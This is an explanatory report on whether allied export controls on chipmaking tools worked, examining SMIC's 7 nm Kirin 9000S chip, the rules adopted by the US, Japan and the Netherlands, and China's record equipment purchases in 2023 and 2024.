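# Did allied chip equipment controls work? SMIC's 7 nm chip and China's purchases of chipmaking tools

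## Chipmaking tools and the export rules up to January 2024

Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted which chipmaking machines their companies may sell to China. All three governments cite security. Advanced chips run artificial intelligence systems and some modern weapons, and a country that cannot buy the machines will find it hard to make the chips. China's leading producer of advanced processors is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Shanghai foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. In August 2023 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with an SMIC chip of a kind that US rules had aimed to prevent. Some analysts concluded that the controls came too late and had too many gaps. Others think the controls still limited how many advanced chips China could make, or that their main effect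 was to push China to build its own machines.

That chip belonged to the 7 nm "node", a generation of chip manufacturing named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means denser circuits, but it no longer measures the width of any particular feature on the chip.

### The machines and their makers

A chip factory builds circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Deposition tools lay down a thin film. Lithography machines then project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, etching tools cut the pattern into the film below, and inspection tools detect defects and measure whether each layer lines up with the one below. Other machines clean the wafer, heat it or apply the coating. A wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times.

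Five companies sell most of this equipment. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts their share at 80 to 85 percent of the world market. ASML, a Dutch firm, has about 83 percent of the lithography market. Tokyo Electron of Japan and Lam Research of the United States both sell etching, deposition and cleaning tools. The other two firms are also American. Applied Materials competes in most segments except lithography, and KLA specialises in inspection and measurement. The United States is strong in nearly every segment except lithography, so it could not cut China off from these tools without Dutch cooperation. In etching and deposition, a Japanese supplier could often replace an American one.

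Many of these machines are node-agnostic, so the same etcher can work on a 28 nm chip or a 7 nm one. A factory moving from 14 nm to 10 nm and below can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment, according to industry sources cited in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A government that wants to stop 7 nm chips without restricting ordinary ones therefore has few machines it can ban.

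### How older lithography can make a 7 nm chip

Lithography comes closest to being an exception. ASML sells two relevant generations of machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines shine light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and no other company makes them. The finest pattern that either can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

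half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle; water raises it to 1.35, against about 0.93 for the best machines that work in air. The factor k1 stands for everything else in the process, such as the mask and the coating. Physics does not let it fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.28 is close to the best that a factory can manage in practice. For DUV immersion that gives:

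0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

One exposure therefore prints lines about 80 nm apart, centre to centre, while the densest wiring in a 7 nm chip needs lines about 40 nm apart, or a half-pitch of about 20 nm. With an aperture of 0.33 and an undemanding k1 of 0.4, EUV can print a half-pitch of about 16 nm.

Chipmakers without EUV close the gap by multipatterning, which means building one dense layer from several printing or etching steps. The obvious way is to print half the lines, etch them, and then print the other half in between, but any misalignment between the two exposures goes straight into the circuit. Self-aligned double patterning avoids most of that problem. With round numbers, it runs as follows:

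1. The factory prints lines 80 nm apart on a sacrificial layer, then trims and etches them into ridges 20 nm wide.
2. A deposition tool covers everything with an even film 20 nm thick: the tops of the ridges, their sides and the floor between them.
3. An etching tool cuts straight down. It clears the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it standing against the sides, so that each ridge now has a thin wall on its left and another on its right.
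4. A different etch removes the ridges and spares the walls. There are twice as many walls as there were ridges, and they stand 40 nm apart.
5. The factory uses the walls as a mask and etches their pattern into the layer underneath.
6. The walls ran in closed loops around the ends of the ridges, so the wafer goes back for at least one more exposure, which cuts the lines wherever the circuit needs a break.

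The method is called self-aligned because the spacing depends on the thickness of a film, which engineers can control very finely. But if the ridges come out 22 nm wide instead of 20, the gaps between walls alternate between 22 and 18 nm along the whole row. The cuts in the last step must also land on the right line, so the precision with which a machine lays one pattern over another (its overlay) still matters a great deal.

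Each step that multipatterning adds costs money and can ruin chips. Suppose each step spares 99.9 percent of the chips on a wafer. A hundred extra steps would then destroy almost a tenth of them. The share that survives is called the yield, and because a factory pays by the wafer, a lower yield makes each working chip more expensive. CSIS's 2023 commentary *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* estimated that SMIC's process might need three or four passes under the DUV machine where coarser chips need one. A machine that has to print each layer three times finishes a third as many layers a day, so a factory that is short of lithography machines makes fewer chips when it uses multipatterning.

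Even so, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, and according to CSIS its early production in 2017 already had a yield of 76 percent. It later adopted EUV for that node for speed and reliability. A factory can also run the wall-building sequence twice to get lines 20 nm apart, so the shorter CSIS commentary seems too strong in calling the lack of EUV a "hard stop" below 7 nm. But this takes even more steps, and as of 2023 no major international chipmaker had mass-produced 5 nm chips that way.

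### The rules in order

The block on EUV machines came first and required no new law. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that US officials looked for a way to block the sale directly, but US law covered a foreign-made machine only if American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value, and an audit found that this one did not meet that threshold. So Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch instead, and in July 2019 the White House gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch did not renew it.

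The block on EUV machines appears to have held. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any part specially designed for one, and US officials published no evidence (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing by ASML. In July the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the authorities act when enforcement gives them cause, and that they had no such cause at the time (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

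In 2020 the US government targeted particular companies. It first stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei by using a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with US technology. That left SMIC as Huawei's most plausible source of advanced processors. In December the government added SMIC to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to sell to. The licensing policy, which CSIS quotes, set a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and case-by-case review for everything else. Many tools can make both older and more advanced chips, so little besides EUV was "uniquely required", and the Dutch were already withholding EUV.

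The US rules of 7 October 2022, which took effect in stages that month, applied to the whole of China. According to CSIS, they included a country-wide control on a narrow set of advanced deposition tools and their parts, and a far broader end-use control. Under the end-use control, a seller needed a licence for any item subject to US export law if it knew that the buyer would use the item to make advanced chips, defined as logic chips at 16 nm or below and memory chips past comparable thresholds. It also needed one if it knew that a factory made chips but did not know which kind, or if the item would help a Chinese firm build chipmaking equipment. Sellers could expect the government to refuse these licences. The rules also barred "US persons", including American engineers at foreign companies, from supporting advanced production in China without a licence. Whether a seller needed a licence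 for a tool that could make both advanced and older chips therefore depended heavily on what the seller knew and what the buyer chose to tell it.

Japanese and Dutch firms such as Tokyo Electron and ASML could still sell SMIC most of what their American rivals could not, and for most of a year they did so without new export rules from their own governments. In a December 2022 letter to parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), the Dutch trade minister described the US measures as unilateral and said that they affected Dutch companies only indirectly, through American subsidiaries and American staff.

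Japan moved first. Its trade ministry issued rules on 23 May 2023 that took effect on 23 July and required a licence for 23 more types of equipment. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven types for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The list includes many tools in the segments where Tokyo Electron competes with Lam and Applied Materials. The rules apply to every destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes, but the licensing procedure varies by country. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), whose headline describes the rules as made "with exports to China in mind", reported that sales to China would need individual permission while 42 other countries and regions got a simpler procedure.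 China's government objected to the rules, according to a news report on Nordot.

The Dutch rule followed on 1 September 2023. The rule, published in the Staatscourant as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), requires a licence for several deposition tools, for the protective films used on EUV masks, and for DUV machines that can resolve features of 45 nm or less, with k1 set at 0.25, and have an overlay error of 1.50 nm or less. At that k1 value, an immersion machine resolves about 36 nm and a dry one about 52 nm, so the resolution limit covers immersion machines in general, and the overlay limit then exempts the older ones. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that the NXT:2000i and later immersion models needed a Dutch licence and that its other DUV machines did not. The older NXT:1970i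 and 1980i, which print equally fine lines but place them slightly less accurately, came under Dutch licensing only in September 2024.

The Dutch rule allowed exports under licence, and the ministry expected to handle 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. In early 2024 the Dutch government told parliament that it had granted some licences for China, although the trade magazine Bits&Chips, in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, had treated it as an open secret that the government would refuse them. Companies could also complete deliveries to China under licences they already held, provided that they shipped by 1 January 2024. Shortly before that date, the government partly revoked a licence for two of ASML's newest immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected "a small number of customers in China", according to ASML's *Statement regarding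 partial revocation export license* (2024). ASML added that new US rules, published on 17 October 2023, also restricted some immersion machines, but only for a limited number of advanced factories.

### What the governments wanted

Whether the controls worked depends on their aim, which officials stated less explicitly than the later argument might suggest. The most ambitious possible aim was to push China back to older nodes. According to CSIS, the administration hoped the October 2022 rules would return Chinese manufacturing to a level before 14 nm by cutting off spare parts, servicing and advice. SMIC had been selling 14 nm chips since 2019, so the rules' 16 nm threshold covered existing production lines, which supports this reading. But the official purpose, as quoted in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, was to limit China's ability to make chips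 for uses contrary to US security and foreign policy interests, with no mention of a node to which China should return.

Keeping China's chipmaking at its existing level is a more modest goal, and the SMIC licensing policy of December 2020 comes close to stating it. SMIC was making 14 nm chips at the time, and the policy set its threshold at 10 nm.

A third possible aim is to let China make some advanced chips but keep them few and expensive. Multipatterning lowers yield and takes more machine time, so this was probably always the most likely result of banning EUV alone. The closest thing to an official statement of this aim came on 19 September 2023, three weeks after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States had "no evidence" that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. She was defending the policy after the fact, so this measure of success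 deserves some suspicion.

Keeping a lead at the frontier is the aim with the clearest official backing. For years, US policy had been to stay a fixed distance ahead of China, an approach called the "sliding scale". National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan dropped it in September 2022, saying the United States would instead "maintain as large of a lead as possible". By that standard, the policy can succeed even if SMIC improves, as long as TSMC and its peers improve faster.

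The allies stated different goals for their controls. Japan cited international peace and security and gave little further explanation. The Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), a letter from the trade minister in March 2023, lists three goals, as translated in WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023): to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to prevent "undesirable long-term strategic dependencies", and to maintain Dutch technological leadership. The Dutch cabinet had adopted that framework in December 2020, almost two years before the American rules of October 2022. The government's announcement of the final rule, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), describes the measure as country-neutral and does not specify a chip node that China should be kept from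 reaching.

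## August 2023: SMIC's 7 nm chip and Gregory Allen's argument

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Raimondo, whose department runs US export controls, was visiting China. The phone's published specifications advertised satellite calls but gave no information about the processor, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). In ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023), Jordan Schneider read the timing as a deliberate snub because he thought state media was unlikely to have celebrated the phone so loudly without Beijing's approval.

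The phone also brought Huawei back to 5G. The US rules of 2020 had cut the company off from the chips it needed. Early in 2023, it hoped to sell about 30 million phones that year, compared with the 240 million it sold in 2019, according to CSIS. Part of the drop came from the sale of its Honor brand, but the rules had clearly hurt Huawei for about three years.

### How TechInsights identified the chip

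Within days, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart to study their chips, concluded that SMIC had made the processor using N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process. The processor was the Kirin 9000S, designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. It measured 107 mm², 2 percent larger than the older Kirin 9000, and had features that pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer. TechInsights then measured the chip's pitches, the distances between repeated structures such as transistor gates and the lowest layers of wiring. The chip was more advanced than SMIC's 14 nm chips, but its features were larger than those of 5 nm chips.

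The first generation, N+1, was already known. TechInsights had found it in a processor for mining cryptocurrency in July 2022 (*SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*), and SMIC may have been selling such chips since July 2021. It was less clear whether N+1 counted as a 7 nm process. In March 2020 Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, had called reports of a 7 nm process at SMIC incorrect. Two years later Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found that N+1's gate and wiring pitches matched those of TSMC's 10 nm process. But SMIC had packed its circuits into shorter blocks, which raised the density to 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to that of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7 nm processes. Jones therefore put N+1 in the 7 nm class.

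A mining chip is easier to make than a phone processor because it has no dense blocks of built-in memory. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, N+2 supported that memory and the other elements of a full phone processor. So SMIC had made real progress between the two chips. Jones had more or less predicted this in September 2022, when he wrote that SMIC could tighten its pitches and reach a second-generation 7 nm process in 2023.

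### Allen's case against the rules

In October 2023, Gregory Allen, who directed the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies at CSIS, argued in a detailed analysis that the controls came too late to keep SMIC from equipping a 7 nm factory, and that gaps in the controls then let it continue.

Allen started with SMIC's listing in December 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), a Commerce Department rule, required a licence for every item subject to US export law, but the words "uniquely required" weakened it. Companies could truthfully write in their applications that a tool was not unique to advanced chips, and officials, who had to follow the wording, approved the sale. According to Allen, American toolmakers also built many machines in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. These machines often did not count as US-origin goods,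 so their makers sometimes needed no licence.

Licence records support this part of the argument, though less strongly than the headline figure suggests. Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, the period given in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021), the department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion. That was about nine in ten of the applications it received. But companies use only about half of all licences, according to the department, and 121 of the 188 covered non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because of SMIC's listing, as Reuters reported in a story Deccan Herald ran as *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*. The $42 billion cannot be what SMIC actually spent, because it exceeds the $38 billion that all of China spent with the five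 largest toolmakers in 2024.

The House Select Committee on the CCP later obtained figures from two toolmakers covering a longer period. One applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The department approved 110 and denied 22, and the other 64 were still pending or had been returned without a decision. The second company applied for 66 licences up to September 2024, and the department approved 39 and denied 5. The committee thought the exported tools were very likely not advanced, although its data did not list the items. But a machine sold for making 28 nm chips can often help to make 7 nm ones. Industry sources told Allen, however, that after August 2021 the department typically refused applications to supply SMIC's most advanced plants. If so, SMIC had largely lost the chance to equip those plants openly under American licences a year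 before the October 2022 rules.

By then SMIC already had most of what it needed, because it could reuse its 14 nm equipment. In Allen's view, SMIC mainly lacked practice in running its machines in 2021, and it had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. Foreign advisers helped, and after October 2022 SMIC relied on advisers who were not American. In practice, the new rules prohibited American shipments to SN1 and SN2, SMIC's two advanced plants in Shanghai. For shipments to its other plants, the seller had to check the buyer and obtain a signed statement about the tool's use. A supplier might never learn that such a statement was false, and the US government had little control over a machine once it was in a Chinese factory. Allen reported both accusations and denials that SMIC had lied to its suppliers, and said that nobody had offered proof either way.

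Meanwhile, SMIC could buy from Japan and the Netherlands, whose rules came nine and eleven months after the American ones. Allen doubted that those rules would be enough even once in force, because neither country had an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or of the US limits on what its own citizens may do abroad. A company could, for example, route sales through a foreign subsidiary. He cited a World Bank analysis of Japan's 2019 controls on chipmaking chemicals for South Korea. Japanese suppliers had legally moved some production to subsidiaries and joint ventures there, which defeated the purpose of the controls.

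Industry sources told Allen that firms in South Korea, which was outside the arrangement, were supplying spare parts for American machines, maintaining them and training Chinese staff. He treated the Chinese memory chipmaker YMTC as the clearest test of what the United States could achieve alone. In December 2022 Washington adopted a presumption of denial for all licences to export to YMTC, a far harsher policy than SMIC faced, and YMTC had to drop plans for a 232-layer memory chip. Within a year, however, newspapers reported that it was confident enough to restart advanced production with government subsidies, Dutch and Japanese tools, Chinese tools that were improving, and the American machines it already owned. YMTC had been preparing since 2019, with more than 800 staff working full-time on replacing American suppliers.

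Allen concluded that the United States had suffered nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy without getting all the benefits. It had given Chinese firms good reason to stockpile tools and find other suppliers, and then left them time to do both. He doubted that even a complete ban on sales to SMIC would shut SN1 and SN2, since SMIC and its partners could probably create shell companies faster than the Commerce Department could find them. He saw a "clear path" to shutting them only through country-wide restrictions on several kinds of goods, especially raw materials, which the three governments would have to impose together and without warning. He also wanted controls from South Korea, Germany and ideally the whole European Union, allied laws that cover overseas subsidiaries and technical advice, and more money for enforcement. Allen acknowledged that the allies would be much harder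 to persuade if SMIC had bought its tools legally.

Allen thought the controls had missed some of their aims but were not strategically useless. He thought they had probably kept China from making chips more advanced than 7 nm at a competitive cost, and from making chips more advanced than 5 nm at all. The research firm SemiAnalysis went further in its criticism, writing in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were limiting neither China's manufacturing capabilities nor its capacity.

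### How many chips, and at what cost

Industry sources told Allen that SN1 and SN2 together could process 35,000 wafers a month, with roughly a third of that capacity on 7 nm, and that the total would probably reach 50,000 by the end of 2024. SMIC had also planned 35,000 wafers a month of 7 nm production at SN2 alone, and Allen expected it to get there soon. With 550 phone processors on a wafer and every one of them working, that plan would give:

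35,000 wafers × 12 months × 550 chips = 231 million chips a year

In 2023 SMIC had neither that much 7 nm capacity nor that yield. With a third of 35,000 wafers, and the 50 percent yield that his sources reported, the result is much smaller:

11,667 wafers × 12 months × 550 chips × 0.5 ≈ 38 million chips a year

Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023, and industry analysts spoke of 60 million phones for 2024, most or all with SMIC's processors. SMIC could comfortably make enough chips for 2023, but would need to raise its output of working chips by more than half for 2024.

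The yield was the most disputed number. In a separate CSIS commentary, Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch wrote that it could be as low as 15 percent. SemiAnalysis had heard of about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and a single one ruins a chip, so the share of intact chips is e^(−defect density × area), or about 86 percent for a chip of 1.07 cm². That share includes chips that work but run too slowly or use too much power, and SemiAnalysis did not know how many of those there were.

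If Huawei paid $10,000 a wafer, the price Allen took from Apple's 7 nm orders at TSMC, the estimates imply these costs:

| Yield | Basis | Working chips per wafer | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Low estimate, Schleich and Reinsch | 82 | $121 |
| 50% | Allen's industry sources | 275 | $36 |
| 76% | TSMC's early 7 nm production, 2017 | 418 | $24 |
| 86% | SemiAnalysis' defect figure, simplest model | 473 | $21 |

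For comparison, a Japanese research company estimated that Apple paid TSMC $46 for a 5 nm processor and $110 for a 4 nm one. Cost alone was unlikely to stop Huawei. The price of an expensive phone can cover a $36 chip without much trouble, and probably even a $121 one if the government helps. Allen calculated that $4.2 billion a year would cover the full cost of 35,000 wafers a month.

AI chips are harder to make because they are much larger, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Allen suggested that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million a year even at low yields, which seems too optimistic given his own numbers. If random defects ruined half of all 107 mm² chips, fewer than 1 percent of 800 mm² chips, roughly the largest size in use, would be free of defects. Designers can switch off faulty sections, and some AI chips are smaller, so the usable share would be higher. But SMIC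 would still need a considerably better process than the one his sources described to make 10 million a year.

Raimondo said there was no evidence of 7 nm production at scale during a congressional hearing, after Representative Darrell Issa told her that the launch had "bushwhacked" her. According to the House transcript, she said the announcement had upset her and called the lack of evidence the only good news, "if there is any". She did not define scale, so she and Allen could both be right. About 12,000 wafers a month is far fewer than the more than 100,000 that TSMC reached at 7 nm, but it is enough for tens of millions of phones. The lack of evidence also carries limited weight because Washington seemed unprepared. On 6 September Sullivan had said he needed more information about the chip, although Chinese executives had publicly commented on reports of it in July.

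SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity from the number of machines it would have. It had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm plant would have 15 advanced immersion machines by mid-2024. If each printed 165 layers an hour and every wafer needed 60 layers, the plant could finish about 30,000 wafers a month. The calculation overstates output by allowing no time for maintenance, but it also understates it by assuming that all 60 layers need the advanced machines, when only about 40 do. The result is close to Allen's forecast of what SMIC could soon reach.

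Analysts disagreed more about what would come after 7 nm. Jones thought SMIC could in theory reach 5 nm without EUV, but only with restrictive designs and rapidly rising costs. SemiAnalysis estimated that the lack of EUV would raise lithography costs at 5 nm by 55 to 60 percent. Since lithography makes up only about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, the total would rise by about 20 percent before any loss of yield. The firm expected a Chinese 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026. Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery, whom Allen quotes, argued that the years China spent pushing foreign machines past 7 nm would keep it from learning to build its own, which it would have to do starting from much older nodes.

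### What the dates can show

The Mate 60 Pro went on sale five weeks after Japan's rule took effect and three days before the Dutch one did. An advanced wafer usually spends two to three months in the factory, so SMIC must have started making the chips in the first phones before either rule applied, and it had bought its machines even earlier. Hogan (2023) pointed out in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* that SMIC could have bought foreign DUV machines legally before October 2022 or in the months between the American rules and the allied ones.

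The chip cannot show when SMIC bought the tools used to make it. Writing about the mining chip in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Abt explained that a teardown shows structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the tools that made them. The phone is therefore good evidence of the harm done by the delay, but it shows almost nothing about how the Japanese and Dutch rules worked once they were in force.

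The new chip is more mixed evidence on whether the American rules of October 2022 worked. SMIC had made 7 nm chips before those rules existed, and van Gerven, in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale*, was not surprised by the new one, because DUV machines can make chips at this node with multipatterning. But if the administration hoped to push SMIC back to a level before 14 nm, that had plainly not happened, and almost eleven months later SMIC's process had improved. Allen went further and took the phone as a sign that the end-use rule was not working as intended. To establish that, he would have needed to know that tools or parts bought after October 2022 had reached the 7 nm line, but his sources disagreed on whether they had.

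Hogan overreached in the other direction when she called the result a win for the United States. She took the phone's quick sell-out as a sign that Huawei had few chips, but strong demand could also have made it sell out quickly. She also counted a yield of around 50 percent as evidence of minimal improvement, without an October 2022 figure to compare it with.

The foreign direct product rule that had stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips also applied to SMIC, regardless of when SMIC had bought its machines. According to Allen, every 7 nm factory in the world used controlled US technology, and SMIC appeared to have broken the rule. SMIC presumably had much less to lose than TSMC, because it was already under US restrictions and had the Chinese government's backing.

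## 2023 and 2024: China's tool purchases and the rules that allowed them

Chinese factories were already buying foreign tools at a record rate when the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. China imported nearly $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion a year earlier, according to customs data in China Economic Review's *China chipmaking equipment imports hit record highs*. Most of it came from Japan and the Netherlands, whose new export rules took effect on 23 July and 1 September respectively. In the third quarter, imports rose 93 percent from a year earlier to $8.75 billion, and imports from the Netherlands rose more than sixfold, according to Nikkei figures reported by TechNode (2023).

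Purchases stayed high until ASML's permission to ship its newest immersion machines ran out at the end of the year. In November, China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines worth $762.7 million, more than eleven times the value a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*. Taipei Times (2024) put the December figure at $1.1 billion.

The increase for all of 2023 looks much smaller. Asia Business Daily's *China Sweeps Semiconductor Equipment Market* gives a total of $39.6 billion, about 14 percent more than in 2022, but that appears to include machines for making blank wafers and display panels. *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands in past five* (Hsiao, 2024) leaves those out and reports $27.4 billion, up 46 percent. More than half of that increase came from the Netherlands, whose sales rose from $2.56 billion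 to $7.24 billion. The average price of a Dutch machine doubled, from about $14 million to nearly $30 million, so China was buying better machines as well as more of them.

Imports rose again in 2024, after the Dutch deadline had passed. They came to almost $26 billion in the first seven months, a record for that part of the year, according to Caixin Global (2024). The total for the whole year was $47.1 billion, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). Sales figures that SEMI (2025), the industry's trade association, collects from equipment makers show a 35 percent rise in China.

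The most detailed figures come from the five big toolmakers, which gave sales data to a congressional investigation. The resulting report, *Selling the Forges of the Future* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), found that China spent $38 billion with the five firms in their 2024 financial years, which was 39 percent of their combined revenue and 66 percent more than China spent in 2022. In the table below, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published growth rates.

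| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs, all equipment (Asia Business Daily; TrendForce) | about $35bn | $39.6bn | $47.1bn |
| Customs, without wafer and display tools (Hsiao) | $18.7bn | $27.4bn | – |
| Equipment makers' sales in China (SEMI) | – | about $37bn | $49.6bn |
| Five toolmakers' revenue from China (House Select Committee on the CCP) | about $23bn | – | $38bn |
| China's share of ASML's DUV immersion machines, by number (same report) | 26% | 45% | 70% |
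| China's share of ASML's dry lithography machines, by number (same report) | 36% | 52% | 64% |

Customs data understate China's purchases from American firms, which ship many of their machines from factories in Asia, so customs officers count them under other countries. Recorded imports from the United States fell from $2.97 billion to $2.85 billion in 2023, yet Lam Research alone had $1.67 billion of revenue from China in the third quarter of that year, according to *Wafer Wars*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023). Some of the buyers are also foreign companies. The regions that imported the most Dutch lithography machines in early 2024 also have plants belonging to TSMC and Texas Instruments, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* (2024).

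### What the rules still allowed

A Chinese factory's simplest option was to take delivery before a rule took effect. Japan gave two months' notice of its rule, and Chinese imports of Japanese equipment grew fastest in July, the month it took effect, and in December. The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023, but ASML could ship the restricted models until the end of the year. In a statement to TMTPost, reported in *ASML* (2023), the company said its customers knew it would "basically" get no licences for those models after that. Even the American rule of October 2023 took effect only after 30 days, according to ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023).

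Chipmaking tools usually take six months to a year to arrive, according to TechNode, and ASML's take about 18 months, according to Evertiq. Few buyers can have ordered a machine in March and received it by December, so the delay mainly let older orders through. TechNode suggests that buyers may have placed some of those orders because they expected a ban.

Once Chinese buyers could no longer get the newest immersion machines, they turned to ASML's NXT:1980i. The American rule of October 2023 covered this model because it applied to machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nm, while the Dutch limit was 1.50 nm. The American rule applied to machines with even a trace of American technology, but only if the buyer would use them to develop or make advanced chips. Patel and colleagues objected that TSMC, Intel and SMIC had all used the 1980i for their 7 nm processes, and that SMIC could still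 receive it everywhere except SN1 and SN2. More than a hundred Chinese factories were running or under construction, and Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, said that the rule affected "a handful" of factories in China.

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero. The country-wide control on the newest machines seems to have worked, and buyers took the next best model. The difference hardly matters for a 28 nm factory, but a 7 nm line needs more accurate overlay. The committee thought Chinese production of advanced chips on the older machines probably had much lower efficiency and yield.

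Rules for etching, deposition and inspection tools left a similar gap. The country-wide controls covered a little over three dozen kinds of equipment that only advanced production needs. A company that was on no list and said it made 28 nm chips could buy tools that work for both older and advanced chips without a licence. American suppliers could also ship from the Asian factories that Allen had described. According to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), also written for SemiAnalysis, Lam, for example, could not send a certain etching chamber from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory, but it could legally send the same chamber from its plant in Malaysia if no US persons took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

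Entity-based controls also depend on the government knowing which companies to list. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three chipmakers that the House committee links to Huawei, were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The US government did not add them to the Entity List until December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It estimated that more than half of the equipment would come from American companies. One member of the network, Pengjin, was not listed even though it was building a plant across the street from PXW, a chipmaker that had been on the Entity List since 2022.

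Lam's revenue from companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024. Its revenue from all companies that were under restrictions by February 2025, including that first group, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Lam's sales to companies that were not yet restricted but soon would be therefore rose from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. The committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales to substitutes for its restricted customers. That is possible, but a new factory buys most of its tools within a short time, so a few new factories would have produced the same jump without any redirecting.

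Finally, some companies already under US restrictions could keep buying equipment, especially from outside the United States. In 2024 the three American firms sold $786 million of equipment to such companies, 56 percent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Combined sales to them by these two firms had more than tripled in two years. The committee counts a company as restricted if it or a known parent is on any of three US lists, two of which do not govern exports. In most cases Tokyo Electron and ASML needed no American licence.

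These sales add up to about $5 billion, or 13 percent of what China spent with the five firms that year. Buyers that were not under restrictions at the time accounted for the other 87 percent. Stopping allied sales to restricted companies would therefore have affected only a small part of the surge, unless the lists had also grown much faster. The American and allied firms relied about equally on the companies that Washington eventually restricted. Those companies provided 20 percent of Lam and KLA's combined worldwide revenue in 2024, and 19 percent of ASML and Tokyo Electron's.

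### The rules of 2024

The partial withdrawal of ASML's export licence around New Year 2024 had little effect. According to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), which cites Bloomberg, the Dutch acted under American pressure. The affected machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, but ASML would have lost permission to ship them on 1 January anyway. China kept importing older models. In January and February it imported 32 Dutch lithography machines for $1.06 billion, more than three times the value a year earlier. Their average price was about $33 million, down from $48 million in November. This is consistent with a switch away from the newest models, although both averages mix immersion machines with cheaper dry ones.

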